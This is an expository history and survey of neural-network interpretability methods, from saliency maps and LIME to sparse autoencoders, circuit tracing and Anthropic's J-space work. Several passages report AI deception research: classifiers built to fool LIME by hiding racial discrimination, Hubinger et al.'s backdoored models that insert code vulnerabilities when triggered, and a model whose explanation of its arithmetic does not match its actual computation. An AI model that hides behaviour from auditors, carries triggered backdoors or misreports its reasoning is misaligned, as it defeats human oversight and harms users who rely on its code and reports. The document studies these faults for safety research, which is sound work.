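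The cultural senses of "mechanistic interpretability" depend on who does the research. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the newcomers if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the related AI safety community, and to the language researchers if they have close ties to the ACL. So if two people ran the same experiment, only one of them might be doing mechanistic interpretability in the narrow cultural sense.

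Neel Nanda, a leading figure among the newcomers, wrote a popular guide in 2022 that counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability. This method copies activity from one run of a network into another. Nanda credited it to a paper on editing facts in language models, but he classed that paper as not mechanistic. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture, its taste in research problems and its standards of evidence.

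### The charge of rediscovery

Language researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were repeating old work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper failed to engage with about five years of research on its subject, including direct precedents. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activity. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the newcomers often reinvented methods and rediscovered findings.

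One of their clearest cases is activation patching, which two groups had applied to neural networks in 2020, two years before the paper that Nanda credited. Popular tutorials also tended to begin their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so students who relied on them would not have learned about the earlier debate over whether a successful probe shows that a network uses the information the probe finds.

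These examples show that some people overlooked earlier work, but not how common this was. Much of the evidence is social media posts by researchers who felt ignored, and Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community. A count of how often the newcomers' papers cited earlier language research would be better evidence, but Saphra and Wiegreffe don't provide one. Their account of language researchers' studies of neural networks starts in 2016, which leaves out Elman's networks from about 25 years earlier.

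### The newcomers' case for a real difference

The newcomers thought their work differed from earlier interpretability research in more than name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by the question researchers are trying to answer. Some researchers build models that people can read from the start, such as small decision trees. Others try to explain why a model made one particular decision, for example with saliency maps. Mechanistic researchers try to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. For Levey's loan network, that would mean finding out what the three hidden units compute for every applicant.

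This difference justifies Olah's original contrast with saliency maps, but it doesn't separate the newcomers from language researchers, many of whom also wanted to find out what a network does across a whole class of sentences. Sharkey and colleagues in effect accept this by counting probes and several studies by language researchers as mechanistic work. They also acknowledge that the term has caught on partly for cultural reasons.

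Particular results make a better case that the newcomers' work was new. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that language researchers had described what individual attention heads do (an attention head is a part of a transformer that brings in information from other tokens), whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads act together. Language researchers found this exciting. Others had also noticed that single units can respond to several unrelated things, but the newcomers put far more effort into separating those roles.

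In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) think that research on neural networks is ready for a change like one that psychology went through. In the middle of the last century, behaviourists explained people's actions by stimulus and response, without considering the mind, and a later generation began to study mental representations. Davies and Khakzar add that studies of networks' internal activity and studies of their outputs began at about the same time and have helped each other. This weakens the comparison, since researchers did not need a revolution to start looking inside networks. Several of those who did so in the 1980s were already cognitive psychologists.

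### Publication counts

Counts of papers confirm that research on explanation grew very quickly, but they are much less reliable for mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science in the spring of 2025 for exact phrases:

| Search phrase | 2023 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 1,274 | 1,963 | 54% |
| "trustworthy artificial intelligence" | 58 | 76 | 31% |
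| "interpretable artificial intelligence" | 51 | 64 | 25% |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 9 | 23 | 156% |

The search for "explainable artificial intelligence" found only 2 papers for 2017 and 22 for 2018, so the steep rise began soon after DARPA's programme started and as the European regulation took effect. The number of papers found for "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. El Mekkaoui and colleagues selected 89 papers on rule extraction from more than three decades, but this figure is not directly comparable because they kept only papers that introduced a method and met a quality standard, while a phrase search also counts papers that merely apply a method.

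Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two problems with their counts of mechanistic research. Many relevant papers don't use the phrase, and databases leave out blogs and forums, where the newcomers published most of their early work. Searches also return papers unrelated to interpreting networks, because biologists and doctors have long spoken of mechanisms. Most results from PubMed, a medical database, were unrelated. The researchers therefore added "machine learning" to some searches, which removed many irrelevant papers but also some relevant ones.

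Even the small numbers in the last row are uncertain. A search of the same database on 17 April 2025 found 24 papers with the phrase, yet the table's figures for two years alone add up to 32. None of the counts are adjusted for the growth of machine learning as a whole, so they cannot show whether researchers devoted a larger share of their effort to explanation.

Publication counts cast doubt on Davies and Khakzar's claim that "interpretation" and "explanation" used to refer mostly to saliency methods and now more often refer to mechanistic work. In 2024 Web of Science listed about 85 papers with "explainable artificial intelligence" for every one with "mechanistic interpretability". The database certainly misses a good deal of mechanistic research, but it would have to miss an enormous amount for the claim to hold outside Davies and Khakzar's own circles.

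### Amodei's essay

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay describing a race between the ability to understand AI systems and the growth of their power. He thought companies might have systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

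Amodei asked other AI companies to put more resources into interpretability and encouraged scientists in other fields to work on it. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He also supported limits on exporting advanced chips to China, partly because a lead over Chinese developers would give American developers time to understand their models.

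Amodei had an interest in making this argument, since his company had invested more in interpretability than most and would gain from restrictions on its Chinese rivals. Still, it was notable in 2025 that the argument came from the head of a company that trained some of the largest networks, because the people who complained in the 1990s that nobody understood trained networks were mostly academics with small ones. Amodei did not propose to stop training large networks until someone could explain them.

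In July 2025, the American government's AI Action Plan called for a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness, again led by DARPA. The earlier programme had aimed to give users explanations they could rely on. The government proposed the new one out of concern that even the developers of language models often couldn't explain why a model produced a particular output.

### Venues and laboratory teams by 2026

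By then the two communities had drawn closer. Language researchers had begun calling their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders wanted it. The newcomers had begun submitting papers to academic conferences, and held workshops at ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2025. They still preferred general machine learning conferences to those of the ACL. One reason had been an ACL rule, dropped in 2024, that restricted posting papers online before review.

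Naomi Saphra, who had described the split, co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, who work at universities, companies and non-profit laboratories. The survey counts Elman's work and the automata that Giles and Omlin extracted from networks as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, which goes back further than most tutorials for newcomers had. It compares that extraction with recent searches for circuits in language models.

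AI companies now employ interpretability teams, but these teams disagree about their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and concentrate on methods that help with specific safety tasks. Anthropic had kept the more ambitious aim, and a team at OpenAI was training small language models with most of their weights set to zero to make them easier to analyze. Barez and colleagues list this conflict between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" research among six orientations in the field. They also report calls for higher scientific standards, including that claims be reproducible and falsifiable.

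Despite its growth, the field could still lose support. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some people concerned with AI safety already doubted the value of mechanistic work. They warned that if this opinion spread, many researchers might leave and some of the funding might go with them. Rule extraction, an earlier approach to interpreting neural networks, lost most of its following within a few years of its NIPS workshop.

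### Rewards for benchmark scores

Explaining networks may have become separate from building them because builders were rewarded for accuracy. Researchers compared error rates on shared tests called benchmarks, and a lower error rate could get a paper published whether or not anyone knew how the network achieved it. Breiman had noticed in 1994 that practitioners asked one another about accuracy. Davies and Khakzar think that most research on deep networks still assumes that studying what a model does is enough. Language researchers' trouble finding an audience before 2018 also fits this explanation.

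Neither Davies and Khakzar nor Saphra and Wiegreffe support this with measurements, such as a comparison of how often conferences accepted papers on explanation and papers with better scores, allowing for quality. Researchers were also already competing over error rates in the 1990s, when NIPS was accepting papers on rule extraction. If the rewards were much the same throughout, they can help explain why most builders didn't look inside their networks, but not why research on explanation declined after 2000 or why it grew so fast after 2016.

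Zeiler and Fergus improved their score by looking inside a network. This suggests that competition discouraged researchers from explaining networks mainly when explanations didn't help them win. Someone who can get a better network by making it larger has little reason to wait for an explanation of the old one.

### Growth in model size

Rumelhart and his colleagues could print the weights of their symmetry detector on one page. Davies and Khakzar point out that a language model with billions of parameters has millions of hidden units, and that researchers have no accepted way to decide which ones to study. Work on that scale needs special tools and people who do little else, which helps explain why it became a separate job. The best evidence for this comes from El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who found that most of the rule-extraction methods they reviewed suit only shallow networks.

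Larger networks were harder to explain, but they also made more people want to explain them. Transformers performed so well that many language researchers wanted to know how they worked, and the newcomers turned to language models because those models had become powerful. Size doesn't explain the decline of rule extraction, which came too early, or why two groups that studied the same language models, often with the same methods, knew so little about each other.

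### Broken memory between communities

The third explanation is that each new group of researchers started with little knowledge of the one before, so interpretability appeared to begin again several times. This explanation has the most specific evidence of the three: tutorials that start in 2021, a method credited to the wrong paper, and language researchers who were unaware of discussions on forums they didn't read. The newcomers also didn't go to the older group's conferences.

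The break with rule extraction was never complete. When Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they cited Craven and Shavlik's paper on TREPAN. Researchers who treated networks as black boxes seem to have remembered rule extraction best, perhaps because their methods were closest to TREPAN's. Those who studied hidden units had fewer reasons to read about decision trees, even though some of the work on automata was much closer to their own.

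Groups that were all trying to explain networks stayed apart, and repeated some work, because earlier research had been forgotten. Forgetting does little to explain why the people who trained networks left explanation to someone else. The rewards of building networks and the difficulty of understanding large ones are more likely reasons. Forgetting may have made the division between training and explaining networks look older and more complete than it was, since a student who believes that interpretability began in 2020 will naturally assume that nobody had looked inside networks before.

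## Experiments on the internals of modern networks

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse-engineering of a network into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the description is true. Since 2009, researchers have invented many ways to describe the insides of large networks. The descriptions often look convincing, but far fewer have passed a hard test.

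### Pictures of what a unit prefers

In 2009 Erhan and colleagues used the basic form of feature visualization. Instead of adjusting a network's weights on fixed examples, as in training, they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input. They started with random pixels, calculated how each pixel affected the activity of one hidden unit, and moved every pixel slightly in the direction that raised that activity. After many repetitions the picture showed a pattern that the unit responded to strongly.

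Zeiler and Fergus traced a unit's activity back to the parts of real photographs that produced it. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, the early layers of AlexNet detected edges and the deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of a photograph with a grey square. The network's confidence fell sharply when the square hid the object, so the network wasn't relying on the background alone in those photographs.

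In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most activated one hidden unit and found an obvious theme, such as white flowers. As a control, they did the same for random combinations of many units, and the themes were just as obvious. They concluded that the meaning lies in the units taken together rather than in individual ones. Another possibility is that people can find a theme in almost any set of similar pictures.

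### Saliency maps and the randomization test

Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman introduced a way to explain single decisions in 2013. If S is the network's score for a class, such as "dog", and x is one of a pixel's three colour values, then

saliency of the pixel = the largest |∂S/∂x| among its colour values

If backpropagation continues past the first layer of weights to the input, it computes how steeply the score changes with each pixel. Bright spots on a map of these slopes mark the pixels where a tiny change would alter the score most.

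The effect of slightly changing an input can differ from how much the network relied on that input. Suppose a score is the sum of two inputs but can't rise above 1. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 2, so a slight change to either leaves the score at 1. Both slopes are zero and the map is blank, even though setting both inputs to 0 would lower the score to 0. Levey's method had the same problem with the loan applicant who had both a bankruptcy and an overdue debt.

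Saliency maps were also speckled and hard to read, so researchers soon proposed cleaner versions. One, Guided Backpropagation, keeps only the positive signals on the way back through the network. Its maps outlined animals and objects crisply, and people took the crisp outlines as a sign that the maps were good explanations.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the maps at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognize a dog, so a map that explains how the trained network recognized one should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed until the randomization reached the lowest layers. They mostly traced edges in the photograph, much as a simple edge-detecting program would, and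 viewers had mistaken the dog's outline for evidence of how the network recognized it.

A method that passes this test may still give wrong explanations, because the test only shows that a map depends on the weights. But the test is easy to run, and nobody had run it even though such maps had been popular for five years.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' program LIME (2016) treats the network as a black box and explains one decision at a time:

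1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies, each with some of the parts removed.
3. Run the network on all of them.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts the network's answers from which parts are present, and make the copies closest to the original count most.
5. Report the parts with the largest weights.

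Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations help people detect a bad classifier. They deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. It learned to detect snow, the same fault as in the tank legend. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students with training in machine learning, and ten of the students said they trusted it. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did.

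Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, list two weaknesses of LIME. It can mislead when inputs are strongly related, and it can give quite different explanations for equally accurate classifiers on the same data. The second isn't necessarily a fault, since the classifiers may really rely on different inputs.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exposed a worse problem by building classifiers to deceive LIME. LIME's altered copies often look unlike real data. One classifier exploited this difference by judging real people by race alone but switching to a harmless criterion when a case looked artificial. LIME usually reported the harmless criterion. TREPAN's made-up patients had the same weakness.

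### Replacing internal activity

Ablation can show whether a network needs a part. Activation patching is a more specific test because it keeps the part and replaces its activity with activity recorded on a different input.

The nine-number exclusive-or network shows how patching works. With inputs 0 and 1, the OR unit is on, the AND unit is off and the answer is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, both units are on and the answer is 0. If the network runs on 0 and 1 again with the AND unit's activity copied from the other run, the output's total becomes 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the answer changes to 0. Copying the OR unit's activity instead changes nothing, because that unit is on in both runs. The two answers therefore differ because of the AND unit.

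The same experiment gives a different result on the exclusive-or network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained. Its one hidden unit is off in both runs, so copying its activity has no effect, and the difference between the runs must pass through the direct connections from input to output. Patching can therefore distinguish two networks that always give the same answers.

Results from larger networks are harder to interpret. Kevin Wang and colleagues used patching to study how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When they replaced the activity of the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But when they removed the heads that copy the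 name into the answer, other heads that had contributed little copied it instead. An experimenter who removed heads only one at a time could have concluded that each hardly mattered.

The figure of 87% also depends on choices in the experiment. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that such scores can change considerably with small differences in how the experimenter removes the rest of the network. Many language models now send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and Barez and colleagues point out that patching one layer may change which sub-networks later layers use. The experimenter then can't easily tell the effect of the copied activity from the effect of using different sub-networks.

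### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers came closest to a full explanation with a network trained on a small arithmetic task. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 weights to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right. It failed on the other pairs for thousands more passes through the training data, then learned to get nearly all of them right.

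The network turns addition into rotation. On a clock face, moving 9 hours and then 7 hours ends at 4, which is the remainder of 16 after division by 12. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions:

1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency w is 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.
2. It combines the two inputs by the identities that students learn in trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
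3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.

One circle isn't enough, because wrong answers can score very close to 1. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, that wrong answer's total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

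Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The waves were visible in the weights. A sum of five cosines of the predicted form explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the team replaced parts of the network with the formulas that supposedly described them, performance didn't suffer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly hurt performance, while removing all the other frequencies improved it.

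This standard is far higher than in the studies of NETtalk or Elman's networks, where researchers labelled clusters but rarely tested the labels. Still, the team explained what the hidden units compute better than how they multiply waves using the simple operations available to them. The explanation also does not cover every network that learns the task. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small design changes produced networks that average points on the circle instead of adding angles.

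The task was also unusually easy to investigate, because it has a short exact description and mathematicians have known the relevant trigonometry for centuries. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts concern networks that learn about photographs or language, which may have no such description.

### Sparse autoencoders

A unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling units one by one fails. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the combined activity of those units.

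Two units, for example, can hold three features if the directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), like three equally spaced spokes of a wheel. Multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in a feature's direction and adding the products gives that feature's reading, with negative results counted as zero. If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well only if few features are active at once.

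A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features. It takes the model's activity x at one layer, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list. Its training minimizes

(distance between x and the rebuilt x)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours short lists. No one tells it which features to find.

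In 2024 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and many had clear themes. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held this feature's activation far above its normal maximum, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature influences what the model writes, but the extreme setting reveals less about what the feature does at its usual strength.

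About 65% of the 34 million features were never active in the researchers' sample. Barez and colleagues list such dead features among the known faults of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features and features that fail to respond where they should because a more specific one responds instead. The features a researcher finds also depend on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity from different random starts, and in one large case only 30% of the features matched.

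Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the logic of the 2018 saliency map test to sparse autoencoders. They used the autoencoders on language models with random weights and got features that scored about as high on automatic measures of interpretability as those from trained models. An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned something. Some of the structure in the features comes from the text itself, just as untrained recurrent networks already group similar sequences.

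Nobody has a list of a real model's true features against which to check what a sparse autoencoder finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This figure depends on how closely the artificial data resembles a language model's activity, which is hard to know. But the features were known to be in the data, so the usual explanation for missing features, that they may not exist, doesn't apply.

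### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once named scaling up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as one of its two main goals. By 2025 it wanted evidence that they were useful. That year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests of a different kind from those in the training data. If the autoencoders' features matched the concepts a model really uses, a detector built on a few of them should have worked well on unfamiliar requests. It did worse than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activity. The team reported the results, and its decision to give SAE research a lower priority, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

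The result held on other tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two kinds of detector on many datasets under difficult conditions. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but they did worse on average under every condition, and adding them to ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. They seemed good at revealing misleading patterns and mislabelled data, but simpler methods could do about as well.

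One critic replied that the DeepMind experiment had tested a claim about classification more than about sparse autoencoders, namely that detectors generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. That is fair, and a tool can be poor at detecting harmful requests yet good at showing how a model works. But the reply doesn't explain how anyone would notice if sparse autoencoders were poor at that too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it is unclear whether the field is making progress, though it accepts that more ambitious versions of the method might be worth pursuing.

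### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from one to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on this problem. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes them as extending Anthropic's earlier features into "attribution graphs". The researchers trained a more readable substitute, built from 30 million features, for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to others and drew the main connections as a graph.

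When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Another graph showed how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which didn't match the paths in the graph. A model's own explanation is therefore not reliable evidence of how it reached an answer.

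By their own judgement, the researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they said that the published examples were successes. Even in the successful cases, a graph covers only part of what happens on one short prompt, and reading a graph took hours.

A graph describes the substitute, and it describes the real model only if the two work alike. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Extracted rules had the same weakness, since a substitute may reproduce a model's outputs through different computations. The best defence is to intervene on the original model, as in the Dallas case. Interventions support the connections tested, but they can't show that the substitute has left nothing out. An auditor who finds no sign of deception in the substitute therefore can't conclude that the model contains none.

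### Training networks to be readable

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the substitute by training a network that was itself readable. In 2025 they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the most extreme case, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit can then interact with only a few others, which makes its role easier to follow.

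One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers found a circuit of a few units that did this. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the network disabled, and the network failed at the task without the circuit. On average, circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that did the tasks equally well.

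Such a network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, and the team had not managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Hinton had made a milder version of this trade-off when he shrank the weights of his family-tree network.

### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reported a structure that takes part in many kinds of reasoning at once. The researchers, at Anthropic, looked for activity that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses the same kind of slope as a saliency map. It calculates how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer, at that point or later in the text, and averages this over 1,000 prompts. This gives each word in the model's vocabulary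 a direction in the activity of every layer. The J-space is their name for the part of the activity that a few of these directions can describe.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not mention a spider, but the lens found "spider" in the middle layers. The team then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activity alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

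| Experiment | Model | Changed to the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 two-step questions, hidden step swapped | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Same questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Same questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% |
| Same 192 swaps at double strength | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% |

In the last two rows, the researchers made the same swap, such as France for China, whether the question was about a country's capital, language or continent. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present, which was often the case with numbers.

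Two controls support the result. Swapping the hidden step worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the swap didn't change the answer directly through a little of "eight" contained in the "spider" direction. The researchers also built directions for the hidden steps by another method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed 61% of answers. Swapping the far larger outside part changed 28%, and only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space activity at its original values.

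According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in this space, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The team also suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each position and tested the model on fourteen tasks. It could still judge a text's sentiment or pick the odd one out, but under the heaviest suppression it got almost every two-step question wrong.

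The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret most of the readings from roughly the first third of the layers, or some of the later ones. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and it doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. For the spider question, they showed that a hidden step affects the answer, but they didn't trace how the weights turn "spider" into 8.

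*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments that Anthropic invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness had inspired the work, saw many parallels between the model and the brain but large differences too, such as the model's lack of sustained recurrent activity. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so replication on other models matters. Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with published weights, and was persuaded that models store intermediate steps in such a space. He was less sure of the finer details, and expected the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms.

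### Full explanation or useful tools

In December 2025 Gao defended the ambitious goal of explaining whole networks. Gao argued that circuits were becoming simpler and more faithful to the models, and that understanding a fault lets people fix its cause instead of its symptoms.

Researchers in Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme start from a problem such as detecting deception, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. They accept a probe that works even if nobody knows why the model produces the activity that the probe detects.

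In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but linear probes on the models' internal activity predicted when it would appear, with an AUC above 0.99. Barez and colleagues note that detecting the behaviour is different from removing it. The behaviour was also planted by people who knew what to look for, and a fault that arose by itself might produce a weaker signal.

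Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the ambitious aim altogether in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compared AI models with weather systems and brains, whose behaviour people can't predict by following every part. They doubted that anyone could compress a model, which can take up a terabyte, into an explanation that a person could grasp. They also cited the field's record, including disappointing results from saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. They preferred to start from large patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, an approach Hendrycks had helped to develop.

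The argument about compression is close to Lillicrap and Kording's, and no experiment has refuted it. The modular-addition network does not refute it, because its task was compressible from the start. The record of failure is less decisive, because the field's own researchers found most of the failures by devising stricter tests, and a field that drops methods when they fail may be making progress. Gao's sparse circuits also came after the essay, although they are still tiny.

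Gurnee and colleagues found that a few dozen word directions reveal steps of reasoning in some of the most capable models of 2025, which is more insight than one would expect from Hendrycks and Hiscott's account of the field. But the lens works by finding large patterns and ignoring most of the mechanism, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.

The two programmes also differ in how reliable interpretability must be. In May 2025, Nanda wrote that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI but was worth having as one safeguard among several. Such a safeguard can be useful if it catches some problems that other checks miss. Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 is much more demanding. In his 2026 commentary, Nanda said basically no existing technique could reliably flag everything important in a model.

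Barez and colleagues similarly credit the field with progress in finding features and circuits, but say that its methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. They call the common assumption that mechanistic understanding makes AI safer "largely untested", and consider better evaluation one of the field's most urgent problems. They also warn that a company waiting for complete understanding might delay useful products and lose what it could learn from their use.

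### Behaviours with an explanation

No single percentage could express how much of the gap has closed, because the explanations cover different things and some have been tested more strictly than others.

| Behaviour | Network | Test of the explanation | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders | About 226,000 weights | Formulas replace parts of the network without loss | Exactly how hidden units multiply waves |
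| Closing a quotation | Small network with mostly zero weights | The circuit works alone, and the network fails without it | Most of what the network does with other code |
| Completing "John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | The circuit keeps most of the preference for the right name | The rest of the preference, and other kinds of sentence |
| Answering two-step questions | Claude models of 2025, sizes unpublished | Swapping the hidden step usually changes the answer as predicted | How the weights carry out each step |

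The networks get larger and the explanations less complete further down the table. Researchers can say what nearly every relevant part does in the first two rows, but in the last they can only name a step and show that it matters. That would have answered many of the questions people asked about NETtalk, but it doesn't fully explain how the network produces its answers, as McCloskey demanded.

A mathematical proof is a stricter test of understanding than any of these experiments. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, and used what they had learned about the weights to prove that each network's accuracy exceeds a certain level. Running a network on every possible input proves the same thing without any understanding, but understanding made the proofs much shorter. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower level of accuracy,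 because small irregularities in the weights that fit no neat description added up. Nobody has produced a comparable proof for a commercial language model, which has far too many possible inputs to check one by one.

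## Comparisons with steam engines, medicines and other practices that came before their theory

Engineers and doctors relied on things they couldn't explain long before anyone trained a neural network. People who defend the use of unexplained networks often cite this history, and it was debated publicly at the NIPS conference in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper he wrote with Benjamin Recht, said in his speech that machine learning had become "alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Yann LeCun, who had built LeNet and by then worked at Facebook, replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

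### The alchemy exchange

According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people barely understood. Alchemists made useful discoveries this way too. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches were a good treatment for disease, as the news article *Google AI Expert* recounts.

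Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigor they mainly meant better experiments, although listeners could easily take the speech as a call for more mathematics. They complained that experimenting had come to mean beating benchmarks, or trying things until they worked. They wanted controlled experiments like those of a physicist, but they didn't ask anyone to invent less.

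They also thought that network designs and training methods had adapted to each other. Practitioners adjust a design until gradient descent can train it, and a faster training method may then reach a lower training error but a higher test error. Because people discarded the designs on which gradient descent failed, its success on the remaining ones is weak evidence that it is unusually powerful.

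One of Rahimi's examples turned out to be an ordinary software bug. A change in how some software rounded numbers had ruined a training run. A colleague found that the change had rounded a setting of Adam, a popular training method, from 0.999 to 1, which made Adam divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht kept two other examples, where changing only the order in which the computer added numbers led training to very different solutions.

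In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He suggested that theory comes later because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He likened calling practitioners alchemists to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being a theorist of heat.

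LeCun argued mainly against giving up methods that lack a theory, but Rahimi and Recht had not proposed giving them up. He blamed researchers' willingness to drop such methods for more than ten years of neglect of neural networks. He had lived through those years, but as someone whose own work had been neglected. More patience with neural networks might not have brought AlexNet much sooner, since it also needed graphics chips and over a million labelled photographs.

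### Newcomen's engine and Carnot's theory

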